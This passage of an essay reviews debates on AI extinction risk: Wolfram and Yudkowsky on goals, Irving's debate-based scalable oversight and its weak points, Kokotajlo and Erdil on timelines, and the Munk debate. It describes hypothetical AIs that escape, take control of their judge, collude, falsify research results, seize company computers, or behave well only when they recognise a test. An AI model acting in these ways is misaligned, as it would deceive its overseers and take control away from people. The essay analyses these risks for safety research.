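In his essay, Wolfram draws both worrying and reassuring conclusions from irreducibility. The worrying one is that no rules can guarantee an AI will never do anything bad unless they also prevent it from using the full power of computation. He imagines people agreeing on a constitution for AIs and leaving them to run the world by it. Some of the results would be unwelcome. People could patch human laws in that situation, but AIs that simply follow their constitution would have no way of recognising a mistake in it. Later in 2023, the interviewer Joe Walker suggested to Wolfram that irreducibility makes a mathematical definition of alignment impossible. According to the extract in New Savanna's *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment* (2023), Wolfram agreed and said there is no mathematical definition of what people want AIs to be like.

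Much of this supports Yudkowsky, who had hoped in 2008 to prove that an AI would keep its values when it rewrote itself. Such a proof may still be possible for some AIs, because engineers could choose a design that is easy to reason about, but nobody builds neural networks that way.

Wolfram's reassuring conclusion is that no AI can be the best at everything. He argues that some other program could exceed any given achievement, so in the end there will be an ecosystem of AIs and no single winner. He compares this to nature, which could wipe us out but seems to be in enough of an equilibrium that it probably won't. This is the weakest part of the essay. Stockfish beats every human even though it isn't the best possible chess program, and a better program that exists only as a mathematical possibility doesn't protect anyone. The comparison with nature is not very comforting, because most species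 that ever lived are extinct. Wolfram allows that the ecosystem might arrive only in the long run, and that AIs which learn from people might pick up a "drive to win" against us.

Irreducibility also limits what a superintelligence could foresee. Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that an AI is in the same position as people when it tries to predict an irreducible system, because its computations are no more sophisticated than the system's own. So it couldn't plan every detail of a takeover. But generals can't plan every detail of a campaign either, and an AI would only have to find more of the system's predictable features than its opponents did.

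Yudkowsky answers arguments from unpredictability by saying that you can often predict an outcome without predicting the path to it, as with the chess engine he had described on Bankless. One listener thought that Yudkowsky's argument probably didn't depend on irreducibility at all and that Wolfram returned to the subject far too often.

Yudkowsky seems right up to a point. Wolfram's theory allows for predictable outcomes, so it can't show that extinction is unpredictable. Uncertainty isn't a reason for calm either. If you can't work out the colour of Rule 30's middle cell, you should give black even odds, and even odds of extinction would be appalling. But Yudkowsky can't win the argument with the chess engine alone. People trust the prediction about chess because engines have beaten people many thousands of times, and they can trust the prediction about Rule 30's left end because there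 is a short proof. Yudkowsky has neither a record nor a proof for superintelligence. He needs a separate argument, based on AIs' goals, that AIs with very different designs and histories would nearly all end up killing people.

### Whether a machine can want anything

Yudkowsky and Wolfram had the most trouble with whether to describe AI in terms of motives and purposes. At 1:34:59 they began to discuss whether calling an AI motivated is anthropomorphic, meaning that it wrongly treats a machine as human. From 1:48:10 they spent more than twenty minutes on whether to explain AI behaviour by purposes or by mechanisms.

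Wolfram has long thought of goals as something people supply. In *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, he says that humans contribute the goals and machines can increasingly carry them out. In the 2023 essay, he writes that we might attribute intentions to nature "in a kind of animistic way", but that nature is only following its rules, and that AIs will be the same. In The Trajectory's *Stephen Wolfram*, he similarly described intelligence as one expression of a computational universe that also includes the weather. From that starting point, "the AI will want your atoms" sounds like a figure of speech, and it's natural to ask what it stands for.

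You could describe a chess program, for example, by its code, which determines every move, but you would have to run the code to find out what the moves are. You could also describe the program as trying to win, which lets you predict how the game will end without knowing any of the moves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this second approach the intentional stance, and it doesn't require the program to have feelings or a mind like ours.

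Wolfram has little reason to reject this. In his vocabulary, a goal that lets us predict how things turn out is a pocket of reducibility. In *Future of Science Technology QA May 15 2026 Transcript* (2026), he describes science as a way to form a narrative in our minds that lets us think usefully about what is going on in the world. A description of an AI's goals could be such a narrative.

Wolfram did have a reason to be cautious about attributing goals to AI. People also say that the weather has a mind of its own, but that doesn't help them predict it. We know a chess program's goal because a programmer wrote it in, whereas we have to infer a trained neural network's goal from its behaviour. An AI that has steered towards one thing in every test might steer towards something else outside them, which Yudkowsky also worries about.

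The LessWrong post that quotes the exchange about death also argues that Wolfram accepts a theory as scientific only if it contains no mental terms. According to the post, this is why he wouldn't say that one mind can be objectively smarter than another, that a mind on a computer can be conscious, or that one outcome is better than another. Wolfram did tell Yudkowsky that he had never believed in a "single index of smart", since he is good at some things and bad at others. A reader replied that AI safety doesn't have to answer those questions, because a government can take people's preferences as given and ask only how to satisfy them. The reader is right, and the post also conflates using mental terms to judge what AIs ought to want with using them to predict what AIs will do. Someone can doubt that the judgments are scientific and still accept that the predictions might be.

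Wolfram seems to have accepted roughly that later. According to *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, he eventually found a more abstract way to talk about AIs steering towards goals, and the conversation improved a great deal. Yudkowsky's own 2008 definition of an optimization process would have worked, since it uses no mental terms.

### When they reached goals

Listeners disagree about when the conversation became productive. The same LessWrong listener was "incredibly frustrated" for the first hour and noticed an improvement during the second. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024) places the improvement in the fourth hour, in the chapters on goals and extinction that start at 2:50:30, but also says the two talked past each other less than expected. It estimates that everything in the conversation about computation and AI risk would fit into about 2,000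 words. At an ordinary speaking speed, that is 5% of what they said.

Wolfram thought of goals as the human contribution, but by the listener's account he worked out for himself how an AI might get a goal that nobody intended. Training adjusts a network until it does well on examples, and small accidental quirks in what it has learned might cause unwanted behaviour later. He concluded that an AI would probably have at least one subgoal that its makers hadn't meant to give it.

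Wolfram then asked whether an AI with an arbitrary goal would usually kill people, and his intuition was that it wouldn't. He compared the space of possible goals to the set of possible mollusc shells. Nature produces a huge variety of shells, and each ends up with some role in its environment. Yudkowsky also thinks possible goals vary hugely, but he expects very few of them to leave people alive.

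The comparison with shells leaves out the part of the argument that worries Yudkowsky most. Unlike a mollusc, which can't rearrange the ocean to suit its shell, a superintelligence could rearrange the world to suit its goal. Survival and resources are useful for almost any goal, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence, so AIs with very different goals might all compete with people for the same energy and materials.

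Still, Wolfram had found a weak spot in the argument, and it bothered people who already agreed with Yudkowsky. The LessWrong listener expects AI to kill everyone, but mostly because people are bad at building what they intend, and couldn't see why almost any goal would make an AI "go hard" enough to be dangerous, or why a program that perfectly copied a strawberry cell by cell would usually also destroy the planet. A commenter suggested that copying the strawberry might take decades of new technology and a nuclear war could interrupt the work, so the AI's safest plan would be to take over the world first.

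The listener objected that disabling the weapons would take less effort. The commenter replied that governments would rebuild them, so the AI would have to guard every stockpile of uranium and perhaps every mine, and anything able to do that could take over the world anyway. This is a good reply if the AI insists on near certainty, but a much weaker one if it would settle for a 90% chance of a strawberry. Neither the listener nor the commenter showed that training would produce an AI that insists on near certainty.

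How lethal a typical goal would be is close to a double crux. Yudkowsky expects extinction largely because he thinks a typical goal would be lethal, and Wolfram wouldn't grant that step after accepting the idea of accidental goals. Patel had got stuck at nearly the same place in 2023. At the end, Wolfram told Yudkowsky to firm up his back-of-the-envelope calculations, since they didn't share intuitions. The listener found this exasperating because Yudkowsky had been trying to do that for three hours. But Wolfram had a point. Nobody knows how to do the calculation, because the answer depends on how you count goals and on which ones training tends to produce.

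### Whether Wolfram should have read more first

Many listeners blamed Wolfram. A commenter on LessWrong complained that he hadn't "done the reading" and had given Yudkowsky detours instead of real opposition. Another recalled that, near the end, Yudkowsky compared himself to a man who reports a forest fire and is told that they must first define fire. Someone who interviews researchers for a living thought Wolfram could have saved hours by spending fifteen minutes on the titles and summaries of Yudkowsky's main writings. Wolfram did know that such views existed. In an April 2024 conversation, published by Reason as *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, he mentioned meeting people who were convinced that AIs were "going to eat us all".

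Other viewers thought this misread what Wolfram was doing. In their view, he learns a subject by examining every detail, and he questions even claims he is inclined to agree with because he thinks a scientist should. One of them argued that the audience gained from watching him think it through for the first time, since two well-read opponents would have started partway through the argument. Another said that people rarely reveal much by repeating settled opinions, but that Wolfram's facial reactions to some of the arguments made it easier to guess where he would end up.

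If Wolfram had read Yudkowsky closely beforehand, the first two hours would have been shorter and the audience would have lost little. But his unfamiliarity made the discussion of goals more informative. He might never have mentioned mollusc shells if he had known the standard reply, and because he did, listeners could see which step a very intelligent newcomer finds hardest to accept. He had little difficulty with accidental goals but struggled with the claim that most goals are fatal, so writers who want to persuade people like him should spend more time on that claim.

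Preparation doesn't guarantee a better conversation either. The LessWrong listener found Wolfram less frustrating in some ways than Richard Ngo, who had known these arguments for years when he debated Yudkowsky in 2021. Ngo had seemed to think that people could stay safe by asking an AI only for predictions and taking any actions themselves. The listener compared this to preventing somebody from doing harm by letting them tell you what to do.

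Wolfram is an unusual newcomer to AI risk because he has his own theory of the universe, and much of the time he spent on physics and computation reflects his own interests. Yudkowsky was also partly responsible for the conversation's length. One commenter who mainly blamed Wolfram also thought that Yudkowsky spent too long on contrived examples and didn't check that the other person was still following.

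### Whether it changed his mind

MIRI reported in February 2025 that Wolfram had ended the conversation "not yet convinced" that AI development will cause extinction, but considered himself convincible. Wolfram also said that he couldn't process much of the discussion while it was happening. This encouraged the viewer who had been watching his face. The viewer gave a 20% chance that Wolfram would publicly oppose ambitious AI research within 18 months and a 6% chance that he would become more optimistic, so by these estimates he would most likely keep quiet or stay uncommitted.

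Wolfram appears to have written little about the dangers of AI since the conversation. The *Future Perspectives* category on his website contains only one later essay, *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, from May 2025. None of the ten posts he published between November 2025 and August 2026 has a title about the dangers of AI. *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, from July 2026, still uses irreducibility to explain why programs do things that nobody expected.

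In 2026 Wolfram also prepared to reissue his 2023 essay as an ebook. The announcement of *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2026) lists a chapter called "So Will It End Badly?", as in the original, and describes the future human role as defining goals. This is only weak evidence that his view hadn't changed, since he could have revised the text under the old headings. His offer in February 2026 of his company's technology as a foundation for language models to build on is better evidence, because it would be odd if he had come to expect them to lead to extinction.

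Wolfram may also think that today's models are further from being dangerous than Yudkowsky does. In 2023 he wrote that data mostly passes through a neural network only once, which makes the computation too shallow to be irreducible. In *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), a year after the conversation, he made the similar point that language models do the kinds of task people can do immediately and have to call on outside tools for real computation. This was already out of date, because three months earlier AI systems had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants get four and a half hours for three problems.

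## Debates between specialists who know each other's work

Wolfram and Yudkowsky talked for nearly three hours before they got to what goals an AI might have. In two other conversations, both between specialists, nobody needed the basics explained. At ILIAD III, a conference for alignment researchers held in August 2026, Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving introduced themselves and found their first disagreement within about 80 seconds of starting a 90-minute debate. Irving has worked at several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution. In November, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, two forecasters of AI progress who had been comparing their timelines since at least 2023, appeared together on Patel's podcast.

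### A show of hands

Yudkowsky suggested that he and Irving take turns stating beliefs they suspected the other might reject. The listener would raise his hand higher the more strongly he disagreed. They would use this to see where they disagreed before arguing about anything in depth.

Yudkowsky went first and said he expected the alignment of superintelligence to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving corrected his first answer and indicated strong disagreement. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they also discussed how Resolution's work could reduce the risk, then spent the in-depth part of the debate on scalable oversight.

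The procedure takes little time, since Yudkowsky needed only 20 seconds to state that belief. It also prevents mistakes like Hotz's repeated claim that Yudkowsky had given up foom, which Yudkowsky could have corrected at once by raising his hand.

The height of a raised hand shows how much somebody disagrees, but not why. Yudkowsky's statement was about both institutions and the technical problem. Somebody could reject it because they think the problem is easier than he does, or because they think governments and companies are more competent than he does, and they would raise their hand to the same height either way. A strong disagreement also needn't be a crux. To find out, the speakers would have to ask, for each raised hand, whether changing that belief would change the person's mind about the danger.

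### How two AIs could help a judge

Scalable oversight has to work even for a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment, the example in *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024). A person who doesn't understand the science can't reliably reward an AI for getting such a report right.

Irving's best-known answer is to have AIs debate each other. He proposed it in 2018 with Christiano and Amodei, in a paper that the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* credits as a main source of later work. In the simplest version, two AIs take turns arguing for different answers to a question, a human judge picks an answer, and training rewards the AI that argued for it. The method relies on it being harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

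A debate between two AIs could let a judge deal with arguments far too long to read. If a large claim rests on ten smaller ones, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels, there are a million basic facts at the bottom. One AI lists the first ten claims, and its opponent picks the one it thinks is false. They do the same with that claim, and after six rounds they reach a single fact, which the judge looks up. If the large claim is false, at least one claim below it must also be false, so an opponent that knows the subject can follow the error down to a false fact and win. If everything is true, the opponent loses whichever claims it picks.

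Irving, Christiano and Amodei compared debate between AIs to results in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. A judge who can do only quick calculations can settle problems in the class NP, those whose solutions have short proofs, if one AI supplies the proof. If two AIs debate perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

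The judge in their first, much simpler experiment was a program that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to it. With six pixels, the judge was right 89% of the time, compared with 59% when the pixels were chosen at random.

In 2024, a team led by Akbir Khan tested debate with language models as debaters and humans as judges. The judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read and quote. They got 88% right after reading a debate and 60% without one. Much of this improvement may come from the quotations, though. Researchers at Google DeepMind found the same year that when the debaters had no hidden text to quote, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. That case is more worrying because a superintelligence's advantage over its judge would mostly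 be greater ability rather than access to a hidden document.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The mathematical result assumes perfect play, which hides a serious problem. Beth Barnes and Christiano described it in 2020, after trying out debates between people, and called it the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Suppose an AI defends a false answer with a 1,000-step argument that has one wrong step, and neither it nor its honest AI opponent knows which step is wrong. The opponent may know that the answer is false, but it has to guess where the flaw is, and it guesses right one time in 1,000. Otherwise the judge examines a sound step and sides with the wrong AI. If the judge distrusted all long arguments, correct ones would lose too.

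In 2025, Irving and two colleagues proposed a form of debate in which the opponent estimates how likely each step of the first AI's argument is to be right, instead of having to find the flaw. The first AI must then pick a step and show that the opponent's estimate for it is wrong. An honest opponent could give 99.9% for every step. If the argument has about 1,000 independent steps, those estimates give it only a 37% chance of being sound, but the first AI can't easily show that any single estimate is wrong.

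This clever solution works only for some arguments. If the opponent had said 99.99% for every step, the whole argument would have had a 90% chance of being correct. A judge can't tell 99.9% from 99.99% by looking at one step, so the conclusion must not depend on differences that small. Irving and his colleagues explicitly assume this. It is an open question how many of the arguments that matter in alignment research satisfy the assumption.

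### What the debaters want

Yudkowsky had raised a more basic objection several years earlier, about what sort of mind would do the debating. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) is the last of the typed conversations that MIRI published. In it, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, described a scenario that turns out well. Companies scale up AI and train it by debate with no extra precautions, and the AIs become good enough to solve alignment, or to help govern AI development, before they become dangerous.

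Yudkowsky asked whether there would be a little goal-oriented mind inside the AI, solving scientific problems the way people do. In the discussion that followed, a reader who thought he shared Yudkowsky's objection argued that if the debaters are really trying to win, the best strategy they can find may be to escape and take control of the judge. If they aren't planning that way, he argued, they won't be capable enough to make much difference.

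Shah answered that he was imagining debaters who don't try to win in that extreme sense. People argue to win and plan what to say, but they rarely consider taking over the world to do it, and they are still very capable. Another participant replied that these are points on a continuum. Thinking of a sharp reply and thinking of a way to take over the judge are both searches for whatever gets you what you want, and they differ in how widely and how well you search. Shah accepted the continuum but still saw no reason why an AI would have to be at the far end of it to be useful.

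The reader then conceded that he had offered a false choice, since an AI might try to win within the spirit of the rules. He thought straightforward debate training was more than 50% likely to produce destructive motives. Shah said that a 50% chance of disaster in his own story seemed plausible, or perhaps 30%, and that they didn't disagree all that much. Shah was looking for the argument that made Yudkowsky almost certain of doom, and he hadn't found it. He had never presented the story as a safe plan.

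The fear that the AIs will work together against the judge needs a similar qualification. Two AIs competing for a single verdict can't both gain by cooperating, as players in a prisoner's dilemma can, because whatever one gains the other loses. So debate gives them no reason to collude if they care only about the verdict. If both also want to escape or to gain influence over people, they could both gain by cooperating, and what Yudkowsky told Hotz about AIs making deals becomes relevant again.

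### Irving's written case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-wrote at the UK AI Security Institute, lists what else debate needs: a solution to obfuscated arguments, good judgements from people, and "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the AI tried enough strategies during training and wasn't deliberately holding back. Irving and his colleagues think debate would solve outer alignment, the problem of making sure that training rewards what you actually want, if all of these were in place.

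Their example is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. The argument that this AI is safe has four parts: the AI has become good at debating, an AI that is good at debating is mostly honest, this AI stays honest while it works because training continues, and the company can tolerate some errors.

The last part matters most for the disagreement with Yudkowsky. A mostly honest AI is good enough to run experiments, but not to make decisions that each give it a chance to seize the company's computers. If it falsifies 1% of 10,000 experiments, the company has 100 bad results and a good chance of noticing. But if it takes 1% of its chances to seize the computers, there is a 63% chance that it will have done so at least once after 100 such decisions.

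Yudkowsky thinks that researchers can test AIs only in conditions where failure is harmless, and that the first serious failure will kill everyone. Irving's argument depends on a period in which AIs can do valuable alignment research and people can still recover from their mistakes. The length of that period looks like a better candidate for a double crux than the general difficulty of alignment. Without such a period, Irving's safety case would fail even if researchers completely solved the problem of obfuscated arguments. A long period would give researchers some of the retries that Yudkowsky says they won't get.

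### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research in 2027 and set off an intelligence explosion. He told Lawfare that the scenario was a forecast in the sense that each step was the writers' best guess about what would come next. The whole story can still be unlikely, because ten steps that each have an 80% chance will all happen only 11% of the time. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was one of the critics who called Yudkowsky and Soares's book unfalsifiable.

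Erdil and Kokotajlo already knew how far apart they were. On a podcast from Epoch AI, where Erdil used to work, he recalled a November 2023 dialogue with Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra in which each person's timelines were about three times as long as the next person's. Kokotajlo expected AI to be able to do nearly all remote jobs in about four years, Cotra in 13 and Erdil in 40. The first chapter of Erdil's 2025 interview with Patel was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". In November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040. Full automation isn't exactly the same event as AI being able to do nearly all remote jobs, but Erdil's date has moved from about 2063 to 2040 in three years, while Kokotajlo still expects the decisive step in 2027.

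Patel (2026) writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that he had expected a debate, but Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on much more than he thought they would. They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%.

Patel opened by saying that Kokotajlo thought AI was likely to kill us all within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that misaligned AIs would probably be in control in a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially, but that he didn't think everyone would probably be dead by then. Like Christiano, Kokotajlo separated losing control from extinction, and he made his forecast depend on what companies do.

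Two weeks earlier, Patel had written in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he now expected superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he had thought it was most of a decade away. He therefore began by asking Erdil to explain his view that superintelligence was unlikely to come so soon.

### Where the 20% and the 50% come from

Erdil answered that the main difference was how much he believed in a "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. He stressed that the feedback loop has to continue for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, in which case it might produce ten years of progress in six months. He didn't think the evidence was good enough to give this a high probability.

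The loop depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If it doubles twice, each doubling of efficiency takes 71% as long as the one before, by the same arithmetic Shulman used for chips. If it doubles less than once, the explosion never starts, as Christiano had told Patel.

The table shows how much this matters. Shulman gave Patel a doubling time of eight months in 2023. At that rate, ten years of progress is 15 doublings, or roughly a 33,000-fold gain. Suppose full automation immediately cuts the first doubling to two months.

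| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research | The 15th doubling takes | All 15 take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11 years | 41 years |
| 1 | 2 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.4 | 4 days | 11 months |
| 2 | 11 hours | 7 months |

The 11-hour figure isn't realistic, because training a large AI model takes longer than that. Some other limit, such as the number of chips available for experiments, would slow the process first. But the table shows why two people who accept the same model can expect very different futures. In 2024, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated this quantity for several kinds of software. Their estimates were below one for a chess program and above one for computer vision, but very uncertain, so Erdil's caution isn't surprising.

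Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, though he said it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expected progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, and weaknesses such as today's AIs needing so much data to disappear fairly quickly. To put the chance of an intelligence explosion by the end of 2028 above 50%, he needs both the automation and the explosion that follows it to be quite likely. If automation by then has a 75% chance, for instance, the chance that an explosion also follows by then has to be more than two thirds.

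Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo both saw the gap between their probabilities as fairly small. In one sense they are right. Erdil's 20% means odds of one to four, so he would reach even odds after seeing evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that wasn't. By comparison, the odds implied by Hanson's 1% and Yudkowsky's 10% for foom differed by a factor of eleven. The outcome will also tell us less than people may expect about whose forecast was better. No explosion by 2029 would favour Erdil's 20% over a forecast of 50% by a factor of only 1.6, and an explosion by then would favour Kokotajlo by a factor of 2.5.

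Even these numbers are less exact than they look. Patel summarized Erdil's forecast as around 20% before 2029, then about two years away, without specifying what would drive the explosion. In the conversation, Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years of an explosion driven by software alone. Anyone scoring the forecasts will have to decide which version to use.

### Erdil's predictions for 2027

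Erdil expected that by 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. According to Patel, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

Erdil's predictions are concrete enough to test. Someone could pick 50 games at random and count how many an AI finishes. But the predictions do little to distinguish his view from Kokotajlo's, because a superintelligence could surely play video games. Success would fit both views, while failure would be a bigger problem for Kokotajlo's. The predictions are more useful for showing what long timelines now mean, since someone who expects full automation in 2040 also expects AI to beat every game on Steam within about a year.

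A better test would be whether companies have fully automated AI research by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's other forecasts depend on this step, and he has given a figure for it. "Fully automated" would still need a definition, since OpenAI's agents already do a lot of research work but little of the planning.

### What they think people should do

Kokotajlo wants AI companies to slow down substantially because he thinks they will probably lose control otherwise. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel subtitled the episode with a quotation that fits Erdil's position: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

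That argument is as much about politics as about probability, because a pause that can last only a limited time and depends on public support might be wasted if it starts before people see the danger. Kokotajlo's forecast makes waiting much riskier, since it could leave very little time between when people understand the danger and when it is too late. Christiano made the same point to Patel in 2023, warning that only a year or two might be left by the time the economic trend was clear.

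They agreed that a 20% chance was already enough to require a serious plan, and that nobody had one. So the gap between 20% and 50% doesn't affect whether to prepare, though it may affect when to stop. They also agreed that if superintelligence will require a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China.

Another topic was whether misalignment would slow down recursive self-improvement. A company can't safely hand its research to AIs that cheat or falsify results, so it may have to keep people involved for longer. Irving and his colleagues want to reduce this danger with their debate method. If the method worked, it would make automated research safer and remove one of the obstacles to it.

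The second important crux Patel identified was how well future AIs will treat people once they greatly outnumber and outthink us. The answer depends partly on how much can be inferred from today's AIs mostly seeming nice. In *AI 2027*, the AIs get more dangerous as companies train them harder to succeed at difficult tasks, so good behaviour in an early model is weak evidence of how a later one will behave. But today's models are at least real evidence, unlike most arguments about superintelligence. Patel had tried to make a similar case to Yudkowsky in 2023, using spruce trees and dogs as examples.

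### Why these exchanges were more precise

Shared background saved Kokotajlo and Erdil a lot of time. Erdil had already worked out where he and Kokotajlo differed, so he named the software-only singularity in his first answer. They also had other chances to practise, including an October panel at Jane Street advertised in a sponsor's notice in Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026). Jane Street had hosted Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2011.

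Specialists who know each other's work may still struggle to state their disagreements precisely. Yudkowsky and Christiano had known each other's views for years by 2021, but it still took them a long time to find a forecast to bet on, about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kokotajlo and Erdil didn't need a special procedure to identify their disagreement. Yudkowsky's show of hands works well for people who haven't yet identified where they disagree, but it can't make a vague disagreement precise.

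The choice of topic seems to have mattered more. On Patel's podcast, the same two guests gave percentages and dates for the intelligence explosion, but Patel's account of their disagreement about how AIs will treat us contains no numbers. Forecasters have a rough model of the first question, and the answer will be known within a few years, but there is no agreed way to measure how nice an AI is.

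One of the episode's chapters is about whether AIs will become less nice as they get more powerful. Researchers could try to find out by giving several generations of models the same tests and seeing whether deception becomes more common. Kokotajlo and Erdil could each predict the results beforehand. But more capable models are better at recognising a test, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a falling rate of deception might mean only that the models behaved better because they recognised the tests.

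## Why live debates talk past each other

Kokotajlo and Erdil could put numbers on an intelligence explosion because they were discussing a fairly specific event by a certain date. On 22 June 2023, four scientists in Toronto debated a much vaguer motion, with no date or probability. According to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), it was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat".

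Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion. Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on neural networks. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had led a public call for a pause in AI development. Their opponents were Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute.

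Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* outlines the debaters' opening statements. Tegmark thought that AI smarter than people could destroy them by pursuing the wrong goals, helping malicious users, or outcompeting people at everything. Bengio expected machines as smart as people within a few years to a few decades, and worried that some would try to preserve themselves. LeCun expected engineers to make AI safe as they had made jet engines safe. In his rebuttal, he added that they would start with a machine about as smart as a mouse and check how it behaved before building a smarter one. Mitchell said there was no scientific evidence that AI threatened humanity's existence.

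### Five ways they missed each other

In *Munk AI debate*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) lists five ways the two sides talked past each other. He agreed with the motion but found fault with both sides.

LeCun thought people would solve the safety problem, and he took this as a reason to say there was no threat. Bengio and Tegmark thought people had to recognise the threat to solve the problem. *Munk Debate on AI*, a LessWrong post, quotes Bengio telling LeCun that by proposing solutions he was admitting "there is a problem that needs to be fixed". Byrnes compares this to fire in a city. An outsider can say that fires rarely spread, while the fire chief, whose work keeps them from spreading, thinks about the danger constantly.

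The debaters also kept changing the subject to timing. Bengio said that GPT-4 had shortened his forecasts, and Mitchell said that superhuman AI wasn't coming in the foreseeable future. But Byrnes points out that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, everybody would call it an existential threat. He blames Bengio for nearly conceding that superhuman AI would be worth worrying about only if it arrived within 20 years.

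Byrnes's third complaint is that both sides made arguments that also worked by association, which he thinks helps to win a debate but is a bad way to find the truth. Mitchell compared restricting AI to restricting vaccines because of unfounded fears, which associated her opponents with anti-vaccine campaigners. Tegmark's example of somebody who might misuse a superintelligence was an American mass shooter. Both were making real arguments, but a listener may remember only the associations.

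The debaters also strayed into policy. LeCun used part of his opening statement to argue that companies should develop AI openly and let the public help check it, as people do with Wikipedia. Mitchell warned that restricting AI would deprive people of benefits in science, health care and education. Byrnes wanted them to settle first whether the risk exists. He thought the risk was very high but weakly opposed a proposed ban on large training runs.

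Finally, Mitchell said in both her opening and closing statements that talking about extinction distracts people from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes replied that, by this reasoning, talking about climate change distracts people from obesity. A reader objected that public attention is limited and that people should set priorities. That's true, but Mitchell's argument works only if the risk of extinction is very small, which she had to show.

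### What LeCun and Mitchell believed

Byrnes thinks he and LeCun disagree mainly because LeCun believes he knows, at least in outline, how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient. Byrnes expects LeCun's design to produce AIs that pursue their own interests and don't care about people. If LeCun came to agree, he would also have to give up other arguments, such as his claim that good people will use powerful AIs to stop criminals who have them. That won't work if nobody knows how to build a powerful AI that is good.

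LeCun had said something close to this before the debate, in an interview with its moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, for the Canadian website The Hub. He said he had a possible solution to the safety problem, but his team hadn't built it, "so we don't know if it works". Moments later he said he had a solution and therefore wasn't worried. He also called systems like ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe", but he didn't believe scaling them up would produce human-level intelligence. He bet that something easier to control would replace them within five years.

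Whether large language models will reach human level before other kinds of AI is a crux for LeCun, and people can check it. His bet runs until mid-2028. The leading AI systems are still large language models, although companies now train them to reason in writing and give them tools. If such models reach human level first, LeCun's own view implies that they will be unsafe.

Byrnes would try to persuade Mitchell of four things. The first is that nobody should be 99% sure that a kind of AI is more than 30 years away, because researchers are already working on most of the ingredients that critics say are missing. The second is that 30 years is still the foreseeable future, as it is for city planners and climate scientists. The third is that an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too. The fourth is that a danger can be real even if nobody has a tested mathematical model of it.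 If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching, nobody could calculate the chance that the aliens would wipe us out, but it would be foolish to call that chance negligible.

The point about understanding answers one of Mitchell's main arguments. She said it was a fallacy to imagine an AI that was smarter than people in every way but lacked the common sense to see that fixing the climate doesn't mean killing everyone. This is a fair reply to stories in which an AI misunderstands a request, but it doesn't address an AI that understands the request and doesn't care. Patel made the same distinction to Legg four months later, using Mao as his example. Mitchell had made the same argument two years earlier, in a 2021 podcast debate with the AI researcher Stuart Russell, where she said that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean, according to *Stuart Russell and Melanie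 Mitchell on Munk Debates*.

### A motion both sides could win

Some of the confusion came from the motion. Tegmark told the audience, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", while LeCun called it negligible. They could both have been right, since a negligible risk is still above zero. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, puts Tegmark's estimate above 10%. LeCun compared the risk to that of being wiped out by an asteroid, and Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million. If those figures describe the same period, they differ by a factor of at least ten million, but neither man had to defend his figure to win the debate.

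The word "existential" also caused confusion. Bengio included a future in which people survive but machines are in control, whereas much of Mitchell's case was about whether AI would kill everyone. Von Wendt, a well-informed listener, first reported that Bengio gave a 10% to 50% chance of an existential catastrophe. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop of researchers.

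*Munk Debate on AI* suggests debating whether to slow down research or whether to release the most advanced models openly. Either would be clearer, but both are about policy, which Byrnes wanted to keep separate. The motion "AI is more than 1% likely to cause human extinction by 2100" would have kept the debate on the risk, and Tegmark and LeCun would still have disagreed.

### Whether people will respond in time

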